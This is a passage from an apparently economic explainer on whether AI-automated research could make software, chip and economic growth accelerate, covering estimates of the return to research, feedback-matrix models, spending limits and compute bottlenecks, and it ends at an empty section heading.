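The growth models depend on the return to research, r, which researchers can try to measure, whereas a fitted hyperbola predicts a date from the shape of a past curve.

In the single-loop model, where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software progress accelerates only if r is above 1. With λ at 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 11 per cent less time than the last if r is 1.2, but 19 per cent more if r is 0.8. If people still do half of the research tasks, r must be above 2 for progress to accelerate in the Cobb-Douglas version.

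### Dividing two growth rates

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the technology's growth rate, g_A, by the growth rate of research effort, g_R, which gave about 5 for chips.

For AI, research effort R combines human researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI models that help with the research. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. The reasoning is that a company trying to keep its costs down spends until an extra dollar buys the same progress whichever input it goes to. An input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which total effort rises when that input grows by 1 per cent.

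Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues take threefold for both, and leave out the computing power that runs AI assistants because it was probably a small share of spending. For algorithmic progress they use a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which also found a tripling each year. So

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

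This is exactly the threshold, so a small error in either growth rate changes the conclusion. Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Some cover only *pretraining*, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and others cover the whole training process.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | r if effort triples yearly | r if effort doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
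| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| Pretraining, the 2024 study | 3-fold | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| Whole process, 2025 | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 1.81 |
| Whole process, 2026 | 10-fold | 2.10 | 3.32 |

Using 10-fold progress instead of 2.5-fold raises r from 0.83 to 2.1, which changes the forecast from progress that fades to progress that accelerates strongly. But the 10-fold figure is more recent than the figure for threefold growth in effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, dividing the new rate of progress by the old growth in effort overstates r.

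The rate of progress is also hard to observe. Estimates of the compute behind models released since 2024 are uncertain, and a frontier company may keep its best algorithms from the rest of the industry, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out.

The shortcut also works only if the growth rate is constant. In the idea production function, the growth rate g_A changes at the proportional rate λ·g_R − β·g_A, so the ratio g_A/g_R equals λ/β only when that expression is zero. In a field that has just taken off, or just had a lucky decade, the ratio can be far from λ/β.

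### Chess engines and other software

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers have measured its strength regularly since 2013. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) converts Stockfish's rating gains into efficiency gains, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling of efficiency. This conversion is possible because giving a chess program more computing time raises its rating by a predictable amount. The paper measures research input by the number of tests run each day on the project's shared testing platform.

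The estimate uses 255 data points and allows for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network. The best fit of the idea production function was λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which gives r = 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. That is below 1, but not by enough to rule out 1.

The shortcut of dividing average growth rates would have given a very different answer, an r of 2.4, because Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent. By the fitted exponents, 23 per cent growth in testing can sustain only about 19 per cent growth in efficiency. The faster progress was temporary, and at 55 per cent the growth rate should have been shrinking by about 17 per cent a year. The shortcut overstates r because it treats that temporary progress as if it could last.

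For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues knew only how much efficiency had improved over the whole period. They counted the authors who published on each subject and used Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of plausible values and narrows it with the data.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% range | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
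| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. That estimate also rests on the weakest data. Erdil and colleagues derived its doubling time from the usual two-year doubling for chips and a paper's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

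### Why r is hard to measure

A single data point per field cannot determine λ and β, so the estimates depend heavily on the assumptions made beforehand. The researchers initially gave r a median of 1 and a 90 per cent range from 0.03 to 37.5, and one observation narrowed that range a great deal. But they had also chosen their starting assumptions so that the typical outcome was steady exponential growth in both the number of authors and efficiency, and the shortcut is correct under that condition. It is therefore unsurprising that three of the four medians came out fairly close to the shortcut, and the agreement is little evidence that either method is right.

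More data does not always help. For the American economy as a whole, Erdil and colleagues had 67 yearly figures for productivity and the number of researchers, taken from Bloom and colleagues. Both series rise smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974, so, as with chips, it is hard to separate the effect of extra researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. For that purpose, the 67 figures were worth about 3 independent ones. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). They could reject the equivalent hypothesis for chess (p = 0.004), where testing rose and fell more irregularly.

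AI has the same problem, since staff, chips and efficiency have all grown quickly together. If people move into a field because it is making progress, then progress also causes some of the research effort. Economists usually deal with this by finding a variable that affects progress only by changing research effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable for chess and found none they trusted.

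It is also unclear what to count as effort. Headcounts at AI companies include salespeople and managers. The counts of computer vision authors leave out the computing power used for experiments, which grew alongside the number of researchers, so some of the progress due to extra experiments is attributed to people. The chess data have the opposite problem, because they cover tests but not the programmers' thinking.

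This matters for forecasts in which AI replaces only the researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If salaries were also a third of research spending, and r were 1 for all inputs together, doubling only the researchers would eventually produce just a third of a doubling in efficiency. How much AI could achieve in research without more experiments is a separate and much disputed question.

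### Estimates for AI software

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns once AI can do all AI research. They conclude that AI developers might find ways around two obstacles, the months it takes to train a model from scratch and the computing power needed for experiments. Davidson and colleagues report their range for r as 0.5 to 2, after allowing for the computing power that experiments need.

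In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started from efficiency data and raised the estimate substantially because better algorithms also allow AI to do things it could not do before. They then lowered it, partly because compute for experiments is limited. On their measure, an algorithm that lets each AI researcher run on less compute and also makes it more capable counts as more than one doubling, so their r isn't quite the same quantity as the 1 in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation.

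These results do not independently confirm the earlier ones, because, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge, both papers draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers behind the chess study, and his colleagues. The adjustments for capability and experiments are judgements, and are large enough to move r across the threshold. Davidson and colleagues, reviewing the same evidence, give about a 50 per cent chance that software feedback alone could sustain acceleration if regulation and other human obstacles did not intervene.

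An r above 1 does not show how far the acceleration would go, so Davidson and Houlden also had to estimate the speed-up when companies first deploy AI researchers, how much researchers get in one another's way, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Forethought, the research group that published the paper, gives about a 60 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one calendar year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of AI progress here means a year at recent rates, from both extra compute and better software, but the explosion would have to produce it from better software alone.

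The estimate of software's limits is the weakest part of the analysis. It came from interviewing people about how far efficiency might improve beyond that of the human brain. In an online discussion of *How Quick and Big*, a co-author agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in the simulations, and that a wider range would make very large explosions more likely.

### Algorithms that need more compute

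All these estimates treat algorithmic efficiency as one number that applies equally to small and large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study estimated for 2012 to 2023, and found that efficiency gains differ between small and large models.

Researchers trained small language models, removed well-known innovations and measured how much more compute the older versions needed to reach the same accuracy. Their baseline was the LSTM, the standard language model design until the transformer replaced it after 2017. Together, all the innovations they tested, including the transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects would give 21.7, but the combined saving is smaller because some of the innovations solve the same problem. Rough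 published figures for innovations they could not test brought the total to about 76, which is 290 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

Most of the missing gain appeared only at larger scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one, because its error falls faster as compute grows. Extending the two curves to the compute of notable models in 2023 gave a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more text contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year, somewhat below the 2.5 that Cunningham and colleagues quote from the same research. The transformer and the better rule, whose benefits both grow with scale, account for 88 per cent of the total, counted in doublings.

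The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline model. Suppose a company trains ever larger transformers with one further improvement, mixture of experts, that makes them twice as efficient at any size. Their efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at exactly twice that of an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who kept the LSTM as the baseline would go on recording exponential progress even if nobody had discovered anything new.

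This is a serious difficulty for the software-only loop, which assumes that better algorithms can stand in for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability is

C = min(A, T) · T

where T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 does nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues add that a shortage of compute would also make such algorithms harder to *find*, since their advantage looks small in small experiments.

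Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because companies were planning large runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers, human or AI, would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. The r of 0.37 in the table's first row is probably too low for a world with fixed compute, because it divides progress at small scale by research effort aimed mostly at large scale.

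The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the factor of 352 depends on the fitted curves holding far beyond the range tested. Few researchers have tried to tune LSTMs at large scale, and better tuning could narrow the gap with transformers. Ho and colleagues could not check for scale dependence in their benchmark data because their models did not span enough orders of magnitude of compute. Even so, the finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale fits earlier work on speech models.

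### Running out of easy improvements

An r measured over a decade averages over very different kinds of discovery. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 72 per cent of the gain, measured in doublings, while most other innovations saved a factor of less than 1.5. Returns may therefore fall faster than the ten-year average suggests when AI searches for improvements to an existing design.

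In 2026, Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty described an "apple-picking" model of AI research, in which AI agents quickly find the easy improvements and then get almost nothing from searching further. Suppose a research programme contains 100 possible improvements of 1 per cent each, and today's agents can find 30 of them, which together make the software about 35 per cent more efficient. Ten times as many agents would find the same 30 sooner, but no others. In the idea production function, by contrast, extra effort always produces some further progress.

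A test by METR gives some support. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Contributors to that contest suggested that each 1 per cent of speed-up costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Their curve comes from one run on one task, so it shows that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is.

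Some algorithms also have a natural ceiling. If a routine already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, research can't make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues show how such a limit can spread to the whole system. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, and a hundredfold improvement raises that only to 1.98. Progress comes in a spurt and then stalls until somebody improves the first process. A forecaster who estimated r from the early part of the spurt would get a high value just before r collapsed.

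## Can software, chips and money form a loop that none closes alone?

Estimates of the return to research in AI software fall on both sides of 1, so nobody knows whether better software could keep speeding up its own progress on a fixed stock of chips. But the stock of chips is growing, and AI can help improve chips as well as software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these connections together. In its model, feedback loops that would each fade alone can accelerate when they reinforce one another.

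### Research sectors that help each other

The model gives each research sector, such as AI software or computer chips, its own version of the idea production function. Progress in one sector can raise the productivity of research in another, as when cheaper chips let a company run more AI researchers to improve its software. AI does a share of the tasks in each sector, including ordinary production, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes "explosive", the paper's word for superexponential, when the technological and economic loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

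The exact condition uses a grid of elasticities, the feedback matrix. Each entry is the percentage by which one technology's speed of improvement (dA/dt) rises when the level of a technology rises by 1 per cent. Here is an invented example with two sectors:

| | Software 1% better | Chips 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress | +0.7% | +0.6% |
| Speed of chip progress | +0.5% | +0.3% |

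A technology's growth rate falls unless its speed of improvement rises by at least as large a factor as its level. Suppose software doubles while chips stay the same. The speed of software progress rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or 1.62, but the level has risen by a factor of 2, so the growth rate falls to 81 per cent of what it was. If chips double while software stays the same, the speed of chip progress rises by a factor of 2^0.3, or 1.23, so the growth rate of chips falls to 62 per cent of what it was. Neither loop can sustain its growth rate alone, because both exponents are below 1.

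If both improve, with software doubling 1.57 times for every doubling of chips, the speed of software progress doubles 0.7 × 1.57 + 0.6 = 1.70 times and the speed of chip progress doubles 0.5 × 1.57 + 0.3 = 1.08 times. For both software and chips, the speed of progress doubles about 1.08 times for every doubling of the level. Both growth rates therefore rise, because speed is growing faster than level.

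That factor of 1.08 is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the number by which a matrix multiplies a mix of inputs whose proportions it leaves unchanged, and the dominant one is the largest. For two sectors it is

½ × [0.7 + 0.3 + √((0.7 − 0.3)² + 4 × 0.6 × 0.5)] ≈ 1.08

As Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result, acceleration sustains itself when the dominant eigenvalue is above 1. With two sectors that each fall short of 1 on their own, this happens when the product of the cross-links is larger than the product of the shortfalls. Software falls 0.3 short and chips fall 0.7 short, which gives a product of 0.21. The product of the cross-links is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so acceleration sustains itself. If chips helped software only half as much, that product would be 0.15, the eigenvalue would drop to 0.94, and progress would fade.

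An eigenvalue only slightly above 1 produces slow acceleration. Suppose software initially doubles every year and chips improve 53 per cent a year. From these starting rates, this matrix raises both growth rates in proportion. They double in about ten years, and the formula reaches infinity about 21 years from the start. If chips stopped improving at the start, software's growth rate would instead halve in less than five years.

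### Adding up the returns

The example can also be described using the return to research, r. Suppose AI does all the research, and the size of the AI workforce is software efficiency multiplied by the computing power of the chips. The matrix above then follows from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.9 for software, and λ = 0.5 and β = 1.2 for chips. The returns are 0.67 for software and 0.42 for chips, and they sum to 1.08. When technologies multiply the same workforce like this, the sum of their returns exceeds 1 exactly when the eigenvalue does.

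Davidson and colleagues use this rule of addition in their 2025 note on the three feedback loops. They put r at around 1 for software, perhaps slightly higher. For chip technology, they start from about 3 for human thinking alone, which might double to 6 because better chips also let developers train more capable models. They then lower it to about 4 because the easier improvements have gone, and lower still because experts think the current way of making chips is near its physical limits, but they still expect it to be well above 1. If they are right, chip technology can accelerate without improvements in software, and the invented example is far too pessimistic about chips. It describes what would happen if returns in chip research fell to a tenth or less of their historical level.

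In the note, Davidson and colleagues give rough probabilities that each loop would sustain acceleration if no human decisions slowed it down: about 65 per cent for chip technology alone, 75 per cent for chip technology and software together, and 90 per cent with chip production added. If the software and chip technology loops succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be above 80 per cent. Their 75 per cent figure is lower because they expect the loops to fail together. For instance, if extra intelligence adds little to research, every loop is weaker.

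### How much automation is enough?

Calibrating the full model requires labour's share of national income, the rate at which returns diminish in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI does. The researchers took the rates of diminishing returns from Bloom and colleagues' data and from the 2024 study of algorithmic progress led by Anson Ho. In a column on the paper, Davidson and colleagues report that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector. At 8 per cent, the long-run growth rate doubles. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far towards the threshold as automating a task in the production of goods and services.

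A simplified calculation gives similar thresholds and helps explain why they are so low. Take the number of AI workers to be software efficiency × the computing power a dollar buys × the money spent on chips. Let r be 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.3 for the rest of technology. The last figure comes from the β of 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues' published article gives for the American economy. Suppose labour earns 60 per cent of income and AI does a share f of all tasks. Doubling the number of AI workers leads to f doublings of software, 5f doublings of chips and about 1.5f doublings of output. Of the output doublings, f comes from AI workers producing goods and 0.5f from better general technology. If spending on chips rises with output, the AI workforce gains 7.5f doublings. Growth is explosive when 7.5f is more than one, so when f is above 13 per cent.

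In this version, growth doubles at about 7 per cent automation, close to the published 8. But it gives a chip research task only five times the weight of a production task instead of ten, so the published model must differ in its details. The simplified version is still useful for checking which assumptions matter most:

| Change to the assumptions | Share of tasks at which growth explodes |
|---|---|
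| None | 13% |
| Return to software research of 0.5 instead of 1 | 14% |
| Extra output buys no extra chips | 17% |
| Return to chip research of 2 instead of 5 | 22% |
| AI does no chip research | 40% |

The low threshold depends mostly on chips. Software, whose return researchers have argued about most, barely affects it when AI does the same share of tasks everywhere.

It matters much more in the scenario that Davidson and colleagues simulate, in which AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere. There the formula reaches infinity within six years. In the simplified version, software contributes 1.0, chips 0.25 and output about 0.07, for a total of 1.32. If the return to software research were 0.6, the total would be 0.92 and growth would not explode unless AI did about 6 per cent of the tasks elsewhere. So a small amount of automation outside software can make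 up for a software loop that is somewhat too weak to make growth explode alone. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks, which would raise all these thresholds.

These calculations take the share of tasks that AI does as given. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead models that share as growing with AI progress. The paper separates *efficiency*, the amount of research AI gets out of a unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, from *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Gains in efficiency are like adding more AI researchers. A model without the distinction implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe, which suggests that adding more AI researchers might not be enough. But if better AI can do more kinds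 of task, the feedback itself could push the automated share past a threshold.

### How the economic loop works

In the economic loop, a more capable model brings in more money, which buys more chips, and training the next model on those chips makes it more capable. This needs no new algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop can run in the whole economy or in one company. A single AI company can buy more chips as its revenue grows without raising their price much, and they consider it obvious that this is already happening.

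Without better algorithms, acceleration could continue only if a 1 per cent increase in training compute and data raised income by more than 1 per cent. The loop looks weaker than that for AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues put their revenue growth at around threefold a year, with exceptions such as Anthropic, while the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Revenue has therefore doubled about two thirds as often as compute, even though better algorithms also contributed to revenue.

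For the whole economy the loop is much weaker still. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years, a period in which training compute would rise 125-fold if it kept growing fivefold a year. The economy-wide loop could become stronger as firms find uses for AI.

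AI companies also collect only part of the value they create. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments that asked consumers how much money they would want in return for giving up AI chatbots. The value consumers placed on chatbots was well above the companies' revenue from them. The difference makes consumers better off, but the companies can't use it to buy chips.

The economic loop is also slower than the technical one. A laboratory can use a better training method in its next model, on chips it already owns. In the economic loop, customers first have to find uses for the new model and pay for it, and then companies have to manufacture the chips and build the data centres, which can take years. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect these loops to be slower.

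### Who pays for the chips?

Investors can shorten the delay by paying before the revenue arrives. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies finance their spending mostly from outside investment, so their budgets depend more on what investors expect than on current sales. Training costs have risen faster than revenue, which is consistent with this. In September 2025 the chip maker Nvidia announced a $100 billion investment in OpenAI, one of the largest users of its chips.

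This makes the link from capability to compute depend on investors' beliefs. If a new model persuades investors that much better ones will follow, they may pay for more chips long before the model earns back its cost. They may also stop paying for reasons unrelated to AI's technical progress, such as higher interest rates. Nobody has measured how strongly the money available to AI companies responds to improvements in their models, and Cunningham and colleagues list this among the data they would like to have.

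Fortune (2025) reported two warnings in the week of the Nvidia deal. Deutsche Bank wrote that technology spending would not "remain parabolic", and the consultancy Bain estimated that the industry would fall $800 billion short of the revenue it needed to fund the demand for AI computing power. A *Wall Street Journal* article relayed in Talking Points Memo's *Yet More …* estimated that recouping the investment would require Americans to spend 9 per cent of GDP on AI in 2032, about as much as they spend on food.

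A technology that did a large share of all work could plausibly earn 9 per cent of GDP, so these estimates don't show that investors will lose money. They do show how much current spending already assumes about future revenue. The network model has a similar assumption built in. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, chips and data accumulate in proportion to output, so a given percentage increase in income raises the rate at which companies add computing power by the same percentage. If shareholders or governments took a growing share of the extra income, the economic loop would be weaker. In the simplified calculation above, removing the loop entirely raises the threshold from 13 to 17 per cent.

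### Running out of GDP

A more basic objection to extending today's trends is that spending on AI can grow faster than the economy only while its share of the economy rises, and that share has a limit. Basil Halperin, a co-author of the network paper, calls this problem "running out of GDP" in the title of a forthcoming paper. Cunningham and colleagues count it among the best arguments against acceleration. In their version, productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research.

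Asianet Newsable's *Apollo's Torsten Slok Says AI Capex Is Growing Nearly Twice As Fast* gives figures from Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, for capital spending by the largest cloud companies as a share of American GDP. The share was 0.3 per cent in 2019, 0.6 per cent in 2023 and 1.4 per cent in 2025, and forecasts imply 3.1 per cent in 2027. From 2023 to 2027, that is growth of about 50 per cent a year. At that pace, the share would pass 10 per cent in 2030 and reach the whole of GDP in about 2035, which is impossible. The forecasts behind Slok's figures have it levelling off at about 3 per cent from 2027 to 2029. It could go higher, since investment in housing reached 6.6 per cent of GDP in 2005, but the housing market crashed soon afterwards.

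Suppose spending on compute grows only as fast as the economy, at about 5 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation. Computing power per dollar improves by about 49 per cent a year, so the compute that companies can buy would grow about 1.6-fold a year (1.05 × 1.49). The doubling time of frontier training compute would lengthen from about five months to about a year and a half. A single laboratory could postpone this slowdown for a while by using a larger part of the industry's chips for one training run. Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, since experiments also need compute.

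One answer in the network model is that GDP itself would grow faster as AI took over more tasks, but this would help very little before the explosion threshold. Doubling growth from 2 to 4 per cent a year, which takes 8 per cent automation in the model, would hardly change the calculation above. Even at 12 per cent automation, just short of the threshold, output in the simplified version grows only about 17 per cent a year, far too little to support training costs that rise 3.5-fold.

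Acceleration also doesn't need spending to outgrow the economy. Software research can make better use of existing chips, and chip research can make each dollar buy more computing power. In the simplified calculation these two loops supply 6 of the 7.5, so the GDP limit weakens the case for explosive growth only a little if AI can do enough of the research. Davidson and colleagues say their claim is about what is possible, and they list physical limits on building compute among the factors that will decide what happens. Local politics can also keep money from turning into chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that residents' opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

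If AI can do a large part of software and chip research before spending levels off, the research loops could replace rising spending as the main source of growth. If spending levels off first, perhaps as early as 2027, growth in training compute will slow while people still do most of the research.

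## Can scarce experiments or human judgement stop the loop?

The low automation thresholds in the network model depend on the Cobb-Douglas formula, which rules out bottlenecks, but AI research may well have them. It needs ideas, computing power to test them and training data, and automation mainly increases the supply of ideas. How far the loop can run depends on how well extra thinking can replace the inputs that stay scarce.

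### How well one input replaces another

Economists describe this with the *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) production function. For research output F, made from computing power K and research labour L with equal weights, it is

F = [½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, is the percentage by which a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, here √(K·L).

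Suppose compute K and research labour L both start at 1, and AI then multiplies L by 100 while K stays fixed. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. At σ = 1 it rises to √100, which is 10. At σ = 2, ρ is ½ and output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling, because the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting output.

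| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6 | about 30 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

The feedback weakens well before output reaches the ceiling. With equal weights, a 1 per cent increase in labour at first raises research output by half a per cent, so the return to research, r, must be above 2 for software progress to accelerate. After labour has grown 100-fold, the required r is 1.1 at σ = 2, still 2 at σ = 1, 3.5 at σ = 0.83, about 8 at σ = 0.7 and about 100 at σ = 0.5. Central estimates of r for AI software are mostly between 1 and 2, so a σ even slightly below 1 could stop the loop.

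### Weak links in the wider economy

If every task is essential and the tasks are complements, the slowest one sets the pace. Economists call this the *weak link* argument. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines do the vast majority of such tasks.

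Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the argument to American data since 1950, with σ between tasks set at 0.3. They cite studies of capital and labour, which nearly always find an elasticity below 1, and argue that the figure for individual tasks should be lower still. They also note that the share of private business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, although a chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share should have risen as it got cheaper. At σ = 0.3, a 3 per cent share implies that unlimited computing power for the tasks computers already do would raise output by only about 1.3 per cent.

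Jones and Tonetti estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the economy would have lost 87 per cent of its later growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used), even with machines still improving. They also estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Each automated task became cheap and stopped contributing much to growth, so growth needed a steady supply of newly automated tasks. Automation therefore kept growth going without speeding it up. The estimate relies on asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a measurement they call "heroic".

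Their model also lets automation speed up the search for new ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as the computer industry did, incomes become infinite around 2060, once the last weak links are gone. They label the paper preliminary. Earlier the same month, Coey (2026) quoted slower figures from it in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

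Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that even the fast case, in which growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, is too slow. It predicts at least 30 per cent by then because it assumes automation will come sooner. Historical data can't settle this because they cover machines that took over only a few tasks at a time.

They are also weak evidence about AI research, which involves a much narrower range of tasks than the whole economy. A laboratory can speed up its own work without automating nursing or construction. Its most obvious weak link is computing power for experiments.

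### Wages and chip prices at four laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ between research compute and labour directly. In their model, with compute fixed and AI doing the research, lasting acceleration requires r above 1 if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, it requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. They consider this implausible because a fixed team of humans would then already see progress accelerate.

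They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and for each estimated headcount, average pay, the rental price of computation and research compute. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers, so it should be possible to estimate σ from how much the laboratories increased their compute per employee. Each 1 per cent rise in the price of labour relative to compute went with a 2.58 per cent rise in compute per employee, so the two are strong substitutes.

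Their other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

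| Data used | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the 0.89 estimate is on the other side of the threshold. It would cap progress, though at a high level of about 300-fold with equal weights.

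The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had only a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although it is one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. They warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, so that equation's near-perfect fit (R² = 0.98) is no reason to prefer it.

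The first version has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed σ, and it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Beyond the data problems, they say it is unclear whether researchers need more experimental compute as training runs get larger, and the two versions rest on opposite assumptions about this.

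### What laboratories spend on experiments

Later estimates of research compute are far above one third of training compute. Epoch AI estimated how much OpenAI spent in 2024 on the training runs that produced its released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared that estimate with the spending that two Chinese companies disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

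| Company | Spending on research and training compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest, about 90 per cent at OpenAI, paid for experiments, artificially generated training data, basic research and unreleased models. These figures are for spending and may overstate the computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. They don't by themselves overturn Whitfill and Wu's estimates, since a ratio that is wrong but constant would leave σ unchanged, but nobody has published how the ratio changed over the decade they studied.

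Heavy spending on experiments shows that they are valuable today, but not what would happen if thinking became almost free. Spending shares reflect how much each input contributes at present, so they fix the weights in the CES formula but not σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts compute at about two thirds of research spending. With that weight on compute, every estimate of r for software has to shrink by a factor of three in the Cobb-Douglas case. All the paper's central estimates then fall below 1, so software progress could not sustain its own acceleration even at σ = 1.

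### Cheaper experiments, better experiments and more time

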